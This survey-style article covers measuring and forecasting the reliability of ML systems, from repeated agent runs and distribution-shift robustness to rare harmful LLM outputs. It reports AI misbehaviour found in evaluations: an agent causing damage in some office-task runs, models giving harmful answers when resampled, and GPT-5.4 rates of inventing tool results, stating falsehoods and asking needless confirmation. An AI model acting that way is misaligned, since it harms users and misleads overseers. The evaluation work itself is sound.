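Repeated runs matter most when a failure does damage. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of one office task, and in no runs of the other tasks tested. At that rate, a single run of the task would show no damage 84% of the time, and even a set of eight runs would show none 26% of the time. Most of the other tasks had only eight runs, so the model could still cause damage in up to about a third of runs on those tasks. Forecasting much rarer failures requires other methods.

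### Why runs of the same task differ

Removing the randomness from a model's choice of words does not make an agent reliable. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small models that operate a computer through its screen. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third.

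They also tested stronger agents with cosmetic changes to the screen and, separately, with instructions rewritten to state the success criteria explicitly. The table shows the share of tasks solved in all three runs.

| Agent | Original | Cosmetic changes | Clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% | 38.2% |

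Clarifying the instructions changed the results more than cosmetic differences did. An ambiguous request allows several reasonable outcomes, but the grader accepts only some of them. Some failures that look random therefore come from flaws in the task, although real users also write ambiguous requests.

### Does consistency come with mastery?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that models become consistent on a task once they master it. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. They asked each question in 24 configurations, which combined two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three noise settings (one without noise) and two levels of randomness in the output. A question counts as consistent only if all 24 answers agree.

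Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. On IMDB, where models decide whether a film review is positive, accuracy was 95–97% and consistency 81–94%. If errors had fallen on questions at random, consistency would have been only 33–54%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that measuring robustness may deserve less emphasis, because robustness is likely to improve along with performance.

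The correlation is real, but it doesn't support that conclusion well. Some of it comes from the definition of consistency, which counts a question as consistent if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong in the same way. The share of questions a model always gets right can't exceed its accuracy, so on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions where accuracy averaged 45%, a model could reach high consistency only by repeating its wrong answers.

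Much of the correlation also reflects the difference between easy and hard datasets, whereas someone choosing a model compares several models on one task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point, but consistency was 78% for the larger model and 56% for the smaller. The smaller model answered about 94% of the questions correctly, but at least one configuration changed its answer on 44% of the questions.

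Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did not test closed models or tool use, and say their conclusions may not extend to either. When using tools, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ widely despite having nearly equal success rates. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months of model releases, despite much larger gains in accuracy. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, they also found no systematic relationship between robustness and task difficulty.

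The two papers conflict less than this suggests, because they measure different things. Rabanser and colleagues' robustness score is a ratio of average accuracies, so a paraphrase that spoils one answer and corrects another leaves it unchanged. Their score for consistency between runs is the average of (1 − 2p(x))², where p(x) is the probability of success on task x. This term is 1 both for tasks that always succeed and for tasks that always fail, so consistency can stay flat while accuracy rises.

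A model can also score high on consistency by being reliably wrong. On one dataset in a table-reading benchmark that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use as further evidence, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness score of 14 models (63%) but an accuracy of 4%. Pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only correct runs.

Very high accuracy is a reasonable first sign that a model will be consistent on a task, but repeated runs are still needed when two models have similar accuracy or when occasional failures have serious consequences. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) points out that many papers still report only the success rate per run, often from a single run. Running each task several times would give a more precise success rate, and the same runs could be used to calculate pass^k and pass@k.

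## Whether scores on perturbed images predict accuracy on naturally shifted images

Testers who measure accuracy under noise or attack usually want to know how well a model will do on new, unaltered photographs. To check whether the perturbed scores predict this, researchers test many trained models on both artificial perturbations and natural distribution shifts, such as new cameras, places or weather, and calculate how closely the two sets of scores agree. Most of these studies are observational, comparing existing models that differ in many ways at once.

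### Comparing models of equal clean accuracy

Better models tend to do better on every test, so two scores can agree closely even if neither contains anything beyond clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. One falls from 80% on ordinary test images to 75% on shifted ones, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. To separate robustness from general quality, they define

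effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(clean accuracy)

where β is the shifted accuracy of a typical model with the same clean accuracy. They estimate β from 78 networks with ordinary training, by fitting a straight line to the log-odds of the two accuracies. Every model then has a surplus or deficit on each kind of shifted image, and the question is whether a surplus on perturbed images goes with a surplus on natural ones.

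Partial correlation does much the same in one step. If s is the score on perturbed images, n the accuracy on natural ones and c the clean accuracy, the correlation between s and n with c held fixed is

(r_sn − r_sc · r_nc) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_nc²))

If s and n each have a correlation of 0.9 with clean accuracy and nothing else connects them, their correlation with each other will be 0.81, and their partial correlation controlling for clean accuracy will be zero. A raw correlation of 0.8 may therefore reflect only clean accuracy and provide no evidence about robustness.

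### The study of 204 ImageNet models

The 2020 study by Taori and colleagues is dated, since its models range from AlexNet to EfficientNet, but it remains the most detailed comparison of this kind. The table gives correlations between effective robustness on artificial and natural shifts across the roughly 120 models that had special training, extra data or a modified architecture. The corruption column averages 38 versions of noise, blur, weather and similar effects. The video rows use single labelled frames, except for the two "worst frame" rows, which measure the drop in accuracy from one frame to the worst of its neighbours. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified.

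| Natural shift | Average corruption | Gaussian noise | PGD, radius 0.5/255 | PGD, radius 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.01 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| ImageNet video | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| YouTube video | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet video, worst frame | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| YouTube video, worst frame | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
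| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.13 | 0.05 |

On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, scores under random noise and attacks predict little. Among the ordinary networks, clean accuracy already explains practically all of the variation on ImageNetV2 and 95% on ObjectNet, so there is little left to predict. Sampling error may also explain some of the weak prediction. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images, so a measured accuracy has a standard error of about half a point, and most models' effective robustness there is within one point of zero.

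The pattern is clearer in the video rows, where averages over corruptions best predict accuracy on single frames and attacks best predict the drop to the worst frame. A score seems to work better when it summarizes errors in the same way as the outcome it predicts, which is a modest argument for choosing the measure to suit the use. But the high correlations for the worst frame come largely from adversarially trained networks, whose accuracy dropped less because it started lower. These networks had positive effective robustness on the ImageNet videos, yet Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinary ResNet-50.

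### Few independent models, many correlations

The number of models in such a study overstates the amount of evidence. Of the 204 networks, at least 64 are versions of ResNet-50, and many of the others are closely related. With 120 independent models, a correlation of 0.25 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.41. If similarities among the models make the 120 equivalent to only 20 independent ones, the interval runs from −0.22 to 0.62, which is too wide to tell a useful predictor from a useless one.

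Taori and colleagues correlated 43 individual artificial tests with seven natural shifts, and some of the roughly 300 resulting correlations will be high by chance. With images saved as JPEG files, the test that changes brightness had a correlation of 0.56 with ImageNetV2, one of the highest, and 0.48 with ObjectNet. When the computer changed the brightness in memory instead, without saving the file, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.11.

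Even a stable correlation would not mean that training on the perturbation improves robustness to natural shifts. A ResNet-50 trained with brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.28 points on ImageNetV2, compared with −0.36 for the same network trained without them.

### Shrinking the attack

Reducing the attack radius is a compromise between random noise and worst-case perturbation that needs no noise distribution. Going from 2/255 to 0.5/255 hardly changes the correlations in the table above, and the smaller attack fails as a predictor wherever the larger one does.

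The same compromise exists in training. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) examines adversarial training with a small radius as a defence against effects such as blur and fog. The testbed of Taori and colleagues allows a rough comparison of two radii, alongside other ways of training a ResNet-50, including DeepAugment and AugMix, which use a wide variety of distorted images. The PGD column averages four fairly weak attacks, and the last column gives effective robustness in percentage points.

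| Training | Clean | Corruptions | PGD | ImageNetV2, effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 42.1% | 21% | −0.36 |
| Gaussian noise | 73.0% | 45.6% | 44% | 0.21 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | 34% | −0.08 |
| PGD, radius 4/255 | 62.4% | 32.4% | 60% | 0.53 |
| PGD, radius 8/255 | 47.9% | 23.9% | 47% | 1.35 |

The network trained at 4/255 scores 8.5 points higher on corrupted images than the one trained at 8/255, mainly because it loses less clean accuracy. Both adversarially trained networks keep about half of their clean accuracy on corrupted images, and so does the ordinary network (55%). A radius of 4/255 is still too large to beat ordinary training. The last column rises with the radius, but by less than two points, while clean accuracy falls by 28 points, so the network trained at 8/255 classifies far fewer ImageNetV2 photographs correctly than the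 ordinary one.

AdvProp, a gentler form of adversarial training that avoids that loss, adds adversarial examples to ordinary training and normalizes them separately from the clean images. The testbed contains eight sizes of EfficientNet, B0 to B7, each trained with and without AdvProp. For the seven larger sizes, AdvProp raised accuracy on corruptions such as artificial fog and blur by 4.5 points on average and left clean accuracy about the same. Most of this benefit did not carry over to the new photographs in ImageNetV2, where the effective robustness of these models rose by only 0.14 points on average and fell for B1 and B2.

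The testbed also includes four ResNet-18s trained on the rotations and translations of Engstrom and colleagues, which allow a comparison of average-case training (on single random transformations) and worst-of-ten training on a natural shift. With rotations of up to 30 degrees, worst-of-ten training had higher effective robustness on ImageNetV2, at 0.72 points against 0.19 for average-case training. With rotations of up to 40 degrees, average-case training had the higher value, at 0.73 points against −0.05. These differences are close to the sampling error, so the results do not show which method is better.

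Training on artificially altered images does help with some natural shifts. On ImageNet-R, which shows objects as paintings, sculptures and other renditions, Taori and colleagues found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. A PGD-trained network with a denoising step reached 22.7 points, and its plain accuracy was 5.7 points higher than its ordinary counterpart's. Both kinds of training may make a network rely less on fine texture, which differs between a photograph and a sculpture or sketch.

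### Artificial and real bad weather

Weather should be a favourable case for artificial tests, because some corruptions imitate it directly. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) tested this on segmentation models, which assign a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes photographed in ordinary weather. The artificial test applied 15 corruptions to Cityscapes images at the third of five severity levels. The real test used ACDC, a set of photographs of similar streets at night and in rain, snow and fog.

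Across models, the mean score over the 15 corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with the score on ACDC. The score is mean intersection over union, which is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area that either covers, computed for each class and then averaged over classes. Other scores gave similar correlations, from 0.78 to 0.86 for accuracy averaged over classes and from 0.69 to 0.77 for accuracy over all pixels.

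The agreement varied a great deal between kinds of weather.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Visual resemblance to real conditions is evidently a poor guide to which artificial test will work. Artificial snow looks different from real snow to a person, but it ranked the models almost correctly. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost works because it lays a semi-transparent picture over the scene, which may affect a model much as fog does.

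The evidence is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that researchers no longer need to photograph shifted conditions. The analysis did not hold clean accuracy fixed, and if clean accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with both tests, it would account for the entire 0.759 correlation between them. The paper also lists only 26 combinations of architecture and backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) for Cityscapes, drawn from seven architectures. Even if all 26 were independent, the 95% interval for the fog correlation would run from about zero to 0.65. For snow it would run from 0.72 to 0.94, so the difference between snow and fog is probably real.

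Agnihotri and colleagues compared each model's mean score over the 15 corruptions with its score on the corruption that hurt it most. The worst-corruption score had a slightly higher correlation with ACDC, but the two scores were so highly correlated with each other that the researchers called them interchangeable. The worst-corruption score takes the worst case over types of corruption but still averages over images within each type, so it doesn't measure the tail of p(x), the failure probability of a single image.

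*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger benchmark by the same group, covers 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors. Attacks with a radius of 8/255 were so strong that almost all the segmentation models failed completely, and their scores can't be used to rank them or predict anything. Scores varied more under attacks limited by Euclidean distance, and they rose with clean performance and, less strongly, with the score on the worst corruption. Among detectors, clean performance correlated strongly with corruption scores, while robustness to attack had no correlation with them. The detectors' corruption scores were also close to the minimum, because nearly every detector failed on a few types of simulated motion blur and fog.

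An intermediate measure, such as a quantile or a tail average, can still separate models that all fail under attack, but *SemSegBench & DetecBench* does not calculate one.

### When the size of the shift changes the ranking

Real shifts vary in severity as well as type. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to apply 14 shifts in five graded steps, for example from light to heavy snow or from a photograph to a full cartoon. Small add-on modules for the generator control the strength of each effect while keeping the object's shape roughly the same. Filters removed images that no longer showed the right object, and Dünkel and colleagues ran more than 40 classifiers on the roughly 192,000 that remained.

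The classifiers kept the same order at every step for the cartoon style but not for the painting style, where a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other architectures at small steps and more at large ones. The correlation between scores on perturbed images and accuracy on one fixed test set can therefore depend on how strong the shift in that test set is. A score that helps choose the best model for light snow may not do so for heavy snow.

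The graded steps also give each image a failure point, the smallest step at which a classifier mislabels it. Finding this point is like measuring the distance to the nearest error, but along a single path. Failure points for snow were spread over the whole range, while most of those for the cartoon style fell around one step. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may begin to label the cartoon-style images "comic book", which is an ImageNet class.

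These images are realistic but not natural. In the one check against real photographs, a ResNet-50's accuracy stayed at around 95% through the milder generated weather and then declined, but even at the strongest setting it was higher than on the real photographs of objects in bad weather. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the difference to other problems in the real photographs, such as poor image quality and noise, but a deployed camera would have those problems too.

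### Large studies with many datasets

In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained over 100,000 models with 26 methods to study what happens when several shifts occur together. In most tests, they created the shifts by choosing which images went into the training set. In one shift, nearly all squares are red, ellipses yellow and hearts blue during training, but every shape comes in every colour at test time. In another, some colours never appear during training.

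Combined shifts were on average harder than single ones, but misleading associations, such as between colour and shape, caused most of the loss in accuracy, and adding another shift to them barely changed the results. Methods that helped with one shift tended to help with the others, including methods designed for a single kind. If robustness is this general, accuracy on one shift should predict accuracy on another fairly well. However, Jeon and colleagues did not test noise or attack scores as predictors. They also compared accuracies without holding clean accuracy fixed, so the same pattern could arise because some models are better overall.

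In their experiments, gains on constructed shifts did not always carry over to real datasets. For networks trained from scratch, random image edits such as AugMix raised average accuracy on the constructed shifts from 62.4% to 69.8%, but lowered it from 53.9% to 51.2% on three real datasets of wildlife, satellite and tissue images. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the edits raised accuracy on the real datasets from 61.6% to 68.3%. ADA, a method that trains on adversarially altered copies of the images, followed the same pattern on the real datasets, with 52.9% accuracy from scratch and 69.7% with pretraining.

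Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, come closest to a direct comparison of artificial scores. They fine-tuned nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet on datasets from ten tasks, producing more than 31,000 networks. They tested each network on its own test set, 17 corruptions of that set at five severities, adversarial attacks of two sizes, and one or more related datasets with a natural shift. The study covered 172 pairs of training and shifted datasets.

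Clean error predicted the ranking of networks on shifted data better than any other score from the original dataset. Corruption and adversarial errors added little to the prediction after adjusting for clean error. A factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities behind many scores, supported this result. One factor covered clean, corrupted and adversarial error together, which suggests that the artificial tests mostly measured the same thing as the clean test. A separate factor appeared only in the results on naturally shifted data.

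Accuracy on a different naturally shifted dataset for the same task did add substantial predictive information. A tester who can collect a few hundred labelled photographs from a second hospital or camera may therefore learn more from them than from any number of noisy copies of existing images.

Wenzel and colleagues also found that clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy less reliably than the ImageNet results suggest. In some pairs of datasets, shifted accuracy rose steadily with clean accuracy. In others, networks with nearly identical clean accuracy differed widely on the shifted data, all the networks failed on it, or the two accuracies had no visible relationship. A better score would be most useful where clean accuracy doesn't distinguish the networks. Corruption scores were better predictors for networks trained on artificial images, such as sketches, and tested on real ones than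 for the reverse, so an average over all 172 pairs could hide a predictor that works for certain kinds of shift.

### The comparison nobody in this group has made

None of these studies compares average, intermediate and worst-case scores as predictors of accuracy on naturally shifted images. Taori and colleagues include random noise along with attacks of two sizes, and Wenzel and colleagues include corruptions along with attacks of two sizes, but neither study includes a quantile, a CVaR, an intermediate-q loss or worst-of-k. The studies therefore neither directly support nor directly refute the claim that an intermediate measure predicts accuracy under natural shifts better than either extreme.

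The experiment would not require an especially large amount of computation. Taori and colleagues' original study used a billion predictions, and their public code, *imagenet testbed* (2020), accepts new models and test sets. Testing 100 models on 1,000 images, with 1,000 random perturbations per image, would take 100 million predictions, a tenth as many. The same perturbations would give average-case accuracy, quantile accuracy at a tolerance of 0.01, CVaR, and worst-of-k for every k up to 1,000, and only the worst case would need a separate attack.

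All the scores should use the same perturbation set. If the average came from fog and the worst case from pixel changes, a difference between them could reflect the type of perturbation rather than the choice between average and worst case. One set could be pixel noise, with a radius small enough that the models don't all score zero under attack. Another could be rotations and shifts, where a grid search gets close to the true worst case.

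Choosing the models is harder, because downloading another 200 networks would mostly add relatives of the same few families. It would be better to train a dozen or more architectures in several ways each, including ordinary training, random noise, CVaR, worst-of-ten and PGD at several radii, with repeated runs. Tail scores would then vary between networks with similar clean accuracy. The study would need about 90 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3, and about 200 for a correlation of 0.2. Related networks add less information than independent ones, so the actual numbers would have to be higher.

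The natural tests should include different kinds of shift, such as ObjectNet, ImageNet-R, real weather and data from other hospitals, with a separate result for each. A good first step would be to predict the log-odds of natural accuracy from clean accuracy alone. The analysis would then add average-case and adversarial accuracy, and finally the intermediate score. The key result would be the partial correlation between the intermediate score and natural accuracy, controlling for the other three measures.

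That correlation could be small for a mathematical reason. For rotations and shifts, a simple curve through average accuracy and accuracy on the worst of ten random tries predicted grid accuracy to within about four percentage points, so the third score adds little information to the other two. A third score could add more for pixel noise, because networks with similar accuracy under noise can differ greatly in accuracy under attack.

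A correlation within one collection of models also doesn't show that the score can predict accuracy on new models or shifts. To test that, the formula should be fitted on some architectures and shifts and tested on others, with related networks kept on the same side of the split. The tolerance ρ, the exponent q or the number of tries k should also be fixed before the test, because trying ten values and reporting the best gives the intermediate measure an advantage that clean accuracy does not have. The test should measure the gap, in percentage points, between predicted and actual accuracy on a new shift, for predictions made with and without the intermediate score. It should also include predictions from accuracy on a second natural dataset, as the baseline that the intermediate score has to improve on.

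## Failure rates of systems in use

Once a system is in use, its developer can compare its actual failure rate with the rate that tests predicted. Few researchers have published such comparisons, and the best-documented ones concern language models rather than cameras or cars.

### Weighting failures by how often they occur

Software engineers have long predicted failure rates with an operational profile, an estimate of how often each kind of input occurs in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, applied the idea to neural networks. They divide the space of inputs into small cells and estimate two numbers for each cell i. One is its share wᵢ of the inputs in use, and the other is the probability pᵢ that the network errs on a random input from the cell. Then

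failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

Suppose a harbour camera classifies ships and needs only three cells:

| Cell | Share of photographs | Failure probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Dusk | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Fog | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| All photographs | 100% | | 0.38% |

The camera is expected to misclassify about 4 of every 1,000 photographs. Fog accounts for more than half of these errors, although it appears in only 1% of photographs.

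Real cells have to be much smaller, because every input in a cell must have the same correct label. Zhao and colleagues set the cell size by the smallest distance between two data points with different labels. For a test problem from Siemens Mobility, in which each input is just a point in a square, this gave 62,500 cells. They fitted a smooth density to the data to estimate each cell's share of the inputs, and drew random points inside each cell to estimate its failure probability. If a cell contained no data, they took the network's most common answer there as the correct one.

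The number of cells becomes very large for images, so the researchers compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers and examined only the most common cells. The table compares the predicted failure rates with the networks' ordinary test errors.

| Data | Test error | Average over cells | Weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens problem | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
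| Synthetic points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

The method assumes that the data follow the operational profile. If the test points do too, the test error directly estimates the failure rate, yet the weighted prediction for the sparse points is almost ten times lower. The rule for empty cells probably explains much of this difference, because a network that is wrong throughout an empty cell gets a failure probability of zero there. For CIFAR-10, the prediction is nearly three times the test error because it includes random noise around each image, and nobody knows whether a camera in use would produce that noise.

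The stated confidence is also doubtful. For the Siemens problem, the estimate is 0.4891% and the upper bound at 97.5% confidence is 0.4899%. That bound equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the published variance, but the formula requires the standard deviation, which would put the bound at about 0.88%. Zhao and colleagues had no record of failures in use to show which figure is closest to the actual failure rate.

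### When the profile is wrong

If the harbour turns out to be foggy 10% of the time instead of 1%, and clear days fall to 81%, the same network's failure rate rises nearly sixfold, from 0.38% to 2.17%. A wrong profile wouldn't affect the estimated failure rate if the network failed equally often in every cell. The estimate is furthest off when the profile gives too little weight to the cells where the network fails most often.

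A tail average over inputs gives some protection against this. The worst tenth of the harbour's photographs are all those taken in fog or at dusk, and their average failure probability is 2.9%. The failure rate therefore cannot exceed 2.9% under any profile that makes no cell more than ten times as common, by the same reweighting argument that applies to CVaR over perturbations. The foggy harbour's profile meets this condition. But if the original profile contains no snow, the bound does not apply once it snows, because any amount of snow is more than ten times zero.

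Two users of the same program can experience very different failure rates. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that claims about a language model's reliability should specify the users and conditions they cover. Zhao also distinguishes testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates how often they cause failures. Adversarial attacks are the first kind of test. In a study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many.

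Tests that simply imitate normal use reveal few faults to repair, because most such tests of a highly reliable system end without a failure (*Operation is the hardest teacher*, 2021).

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without failure under a given profile. The method estimates this probability as a range to allow for uncertain prior assumptions. The experiments use benchmark datasets, so they don't show whether the range would contain the failure rate of a model in use.

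### From one network to a whole system

A system may survive an error by one of its parts. Suppose the harbour installs a second network of a different design, with the same failure probabilities in each cell, and the system fails only when both networks are wrong. Multiplying their overall failure rates gives 0.38% × 0.38%, or 1.4 failures per 100,000 photographs. This is far too optimistic, because both networks are weak in fog. If they fail independently within each cell, the correct calculation is

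0.9 × 0.001² + 0.09 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.00041

or 41 failures per 100,000 photographs, 28 times as many.

The system's failure rate is now the average of p² over inputs. Squaring gives more weight to high failure probabilities, as the intermediate-q loss does at q = 2, but here the tail is over inputs. Two classifiers with the same average failure rate can therefore have very different failure rates in a redundant system, which is a practical reason to measure how failures are distributed as well as their average.

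Real systems also have sensors that fail together, human operators and fallback procedures. In his 2025 guide to probabilistic robustness, Zhao describes translating a network's robustness into a system's failure rate as an open research question that needs end-to-end case studies.

### Rare crashes in simulated traffic

Serious crashes are so rare that random test drives seldom include one. Engineers can simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur in real driving, then correct for the difference. Zhao recommends the same approach for any test that combines a search for faults with an estimate of the failure rate.

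Suppose an automated car crashes on one trip in a million, always after another car cuts in. Cut-ins occur on one trip in 10,000, and 1% of them end in a crash. Estimating the crash rate with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 million random trips. Simulating 10,000 cut-ins produces about 100 crashes, which gives the same precision with 10,000 times fewer trips. Multiplying the 1% crash rate by the cut-in rate of 1/10,000 gives the overall crash rate of one in a million.

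The correction requires a reliable estimate of how often cut-ins happen. If they are three times as common as assumed in the city where the car operates, the true crash rate is three times the estimate. The simulation also leaves out some causes of crashes, and simulated drivers may react differently from real ones. Running the simulation longer makes the estimate more precise but fixes none of these errors, so engineers have to compare the estimate with road data. For a crash rate this low, that takes millions of real trips.

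### Testing on the hardest traffic scenes

To avoid collisions, a self-driving car has to predict where it and other road users are likely to move. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) compared a random test of such predictions with three harder ones. They held out roughly 15% of about 45,000 recorded scenes from Waymo's driving data in four ways: at random, by the number of irrelevant road users, by a score for safety relevance, and by road layout. For each split, they trained four standard prediction models and a simple baseline on the remaining scenes.

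The table shows how the models' average errors changed from validation scenes that resembled the training data to the held-out scenes. Position error is the distance between the actual final position and the closest of six predictions. A "predicted collision" is a predicted path that comes within 0.25 metres of another road user's actual path.

| Held-out scenes | Final position error | Predicted collisions |
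|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Most irrelevant road users | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| Highest safety relevance | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Different road layouts | +13.0% | −5.4% |

The random test gave almost no indication of these increases, but it was enough to rank the models by final position error, because their order was the same on all four sets of held-out scenes. The harder tests mainly changed the size of the expected error. AutoBot's rate of predicted collisions rose from 1.6% in random scenes to 3.2% in the most safety-relevant ones. This was the largest relative increase among the five models, but AutoBot still had the lowest rate in both tests.

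No single one of the harder tests would have revealed every weakness. One test uses scenes with many irrelevant road users and removes those road users. Predicted collisions then fall because there are fewer road users to collide with, while position errors rise. These tests also differ from CVaR over scenes, because Navarro and colleagues select scenes by their features rather than by the model's losses.

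Each model was trained only once per split, so some of the differences may be due to chance. More importantly, the predictions were never used to drive a car. The results show that performance on a random test can differ greatly from performance on a chosen tail, but they don't show which better predicts crashes on the road.

### Extrapolating the riskiest queries

Tests of a language model are small compared with the billions of queries it receives in use. Jones and colleagues try to account for this difference by studying the queries most likely to cause a harmful answer. For each test query, they measure the probability p that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. They then estimate Q(n), the level that p exceeds for only one query in n, so Q(1,000) is roughly the highest p to expect among 1,000 queries.

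The method converts each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assumes that for high scores

ln P[score > ψ] ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. On the original scale, this means −ln Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. Then −ln Q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two thirds twice more gives 4.1 at n = 100,000, where Q is about 1.7%. The developer should expect one query among 100,000 to reach that level, even if no query in a test of 1,000 came close to it.

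Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these as the test and 10,000 to 90,000 others as a simulated deployment. In most experiments, p was the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little computation to calculate.

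For the highest p in the deployment, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. With 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Underestimates matter most because they may lead a developer to believe that a dangerous model is safe.

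They also forecast the probability that at least one answer in the deployment would contain the harmful text. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. In a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model now several generations old, the forecasts of the highest p were off by a factor of only about 1.5.

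The upper tail of p over queries predicted rarer failures on queries from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not compare the forecasts with failures among real users or test what happens when the queries change.

### Where the extrapolation can fail

According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), a forecast is accurate only if the tail stays on a straight line up to the size of the deployment and the test includes the kinds of task that will have the highest scores in use. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind. A test of 1,000 queries has only about a 10% chance of including one, but 100,000 users' queries will include about ten. If the test includes none, the fitted line doesn't account for the dangerous kind, and the forecast can be far too low. In the paper's results for natural prompts, the highest scores in the deployment set were above the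 fitted line.

Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewrites of a query, with no attempt to trick the model, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A test that includes only one wording of each request may therefore miss the wordings that cause most of the harm.

Testing only one answer per query can miss harmful answers that appear when the query is repeated. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the model always chose the most probable next word. When Angell and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. The models had the same failure rate in the first test, but a user who asks repeatedly could notice a difference between them.

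Rare harmful answers can be measured with fewer samples by pushing the model's internal activations in a direction that makes such answers more common, then weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This gave estimates comparable to plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The estimates can reportedly also predict average and worst-case harm on queries outside the test set. However, the comparison used prepared queries instead of records of use.

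### Rates before and after release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared failure rates predicted before release with those in real use. They took a random sample of OpenAI's recorded conversations with earlier models, removed the last reply from each and had the new model write its own. A separate model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they used the same procedure to measure the rates in real conversations with the new model.

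The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as rates per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues revised the forecasts after the release but finalized them before looking at the rates in use.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
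| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting false information as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
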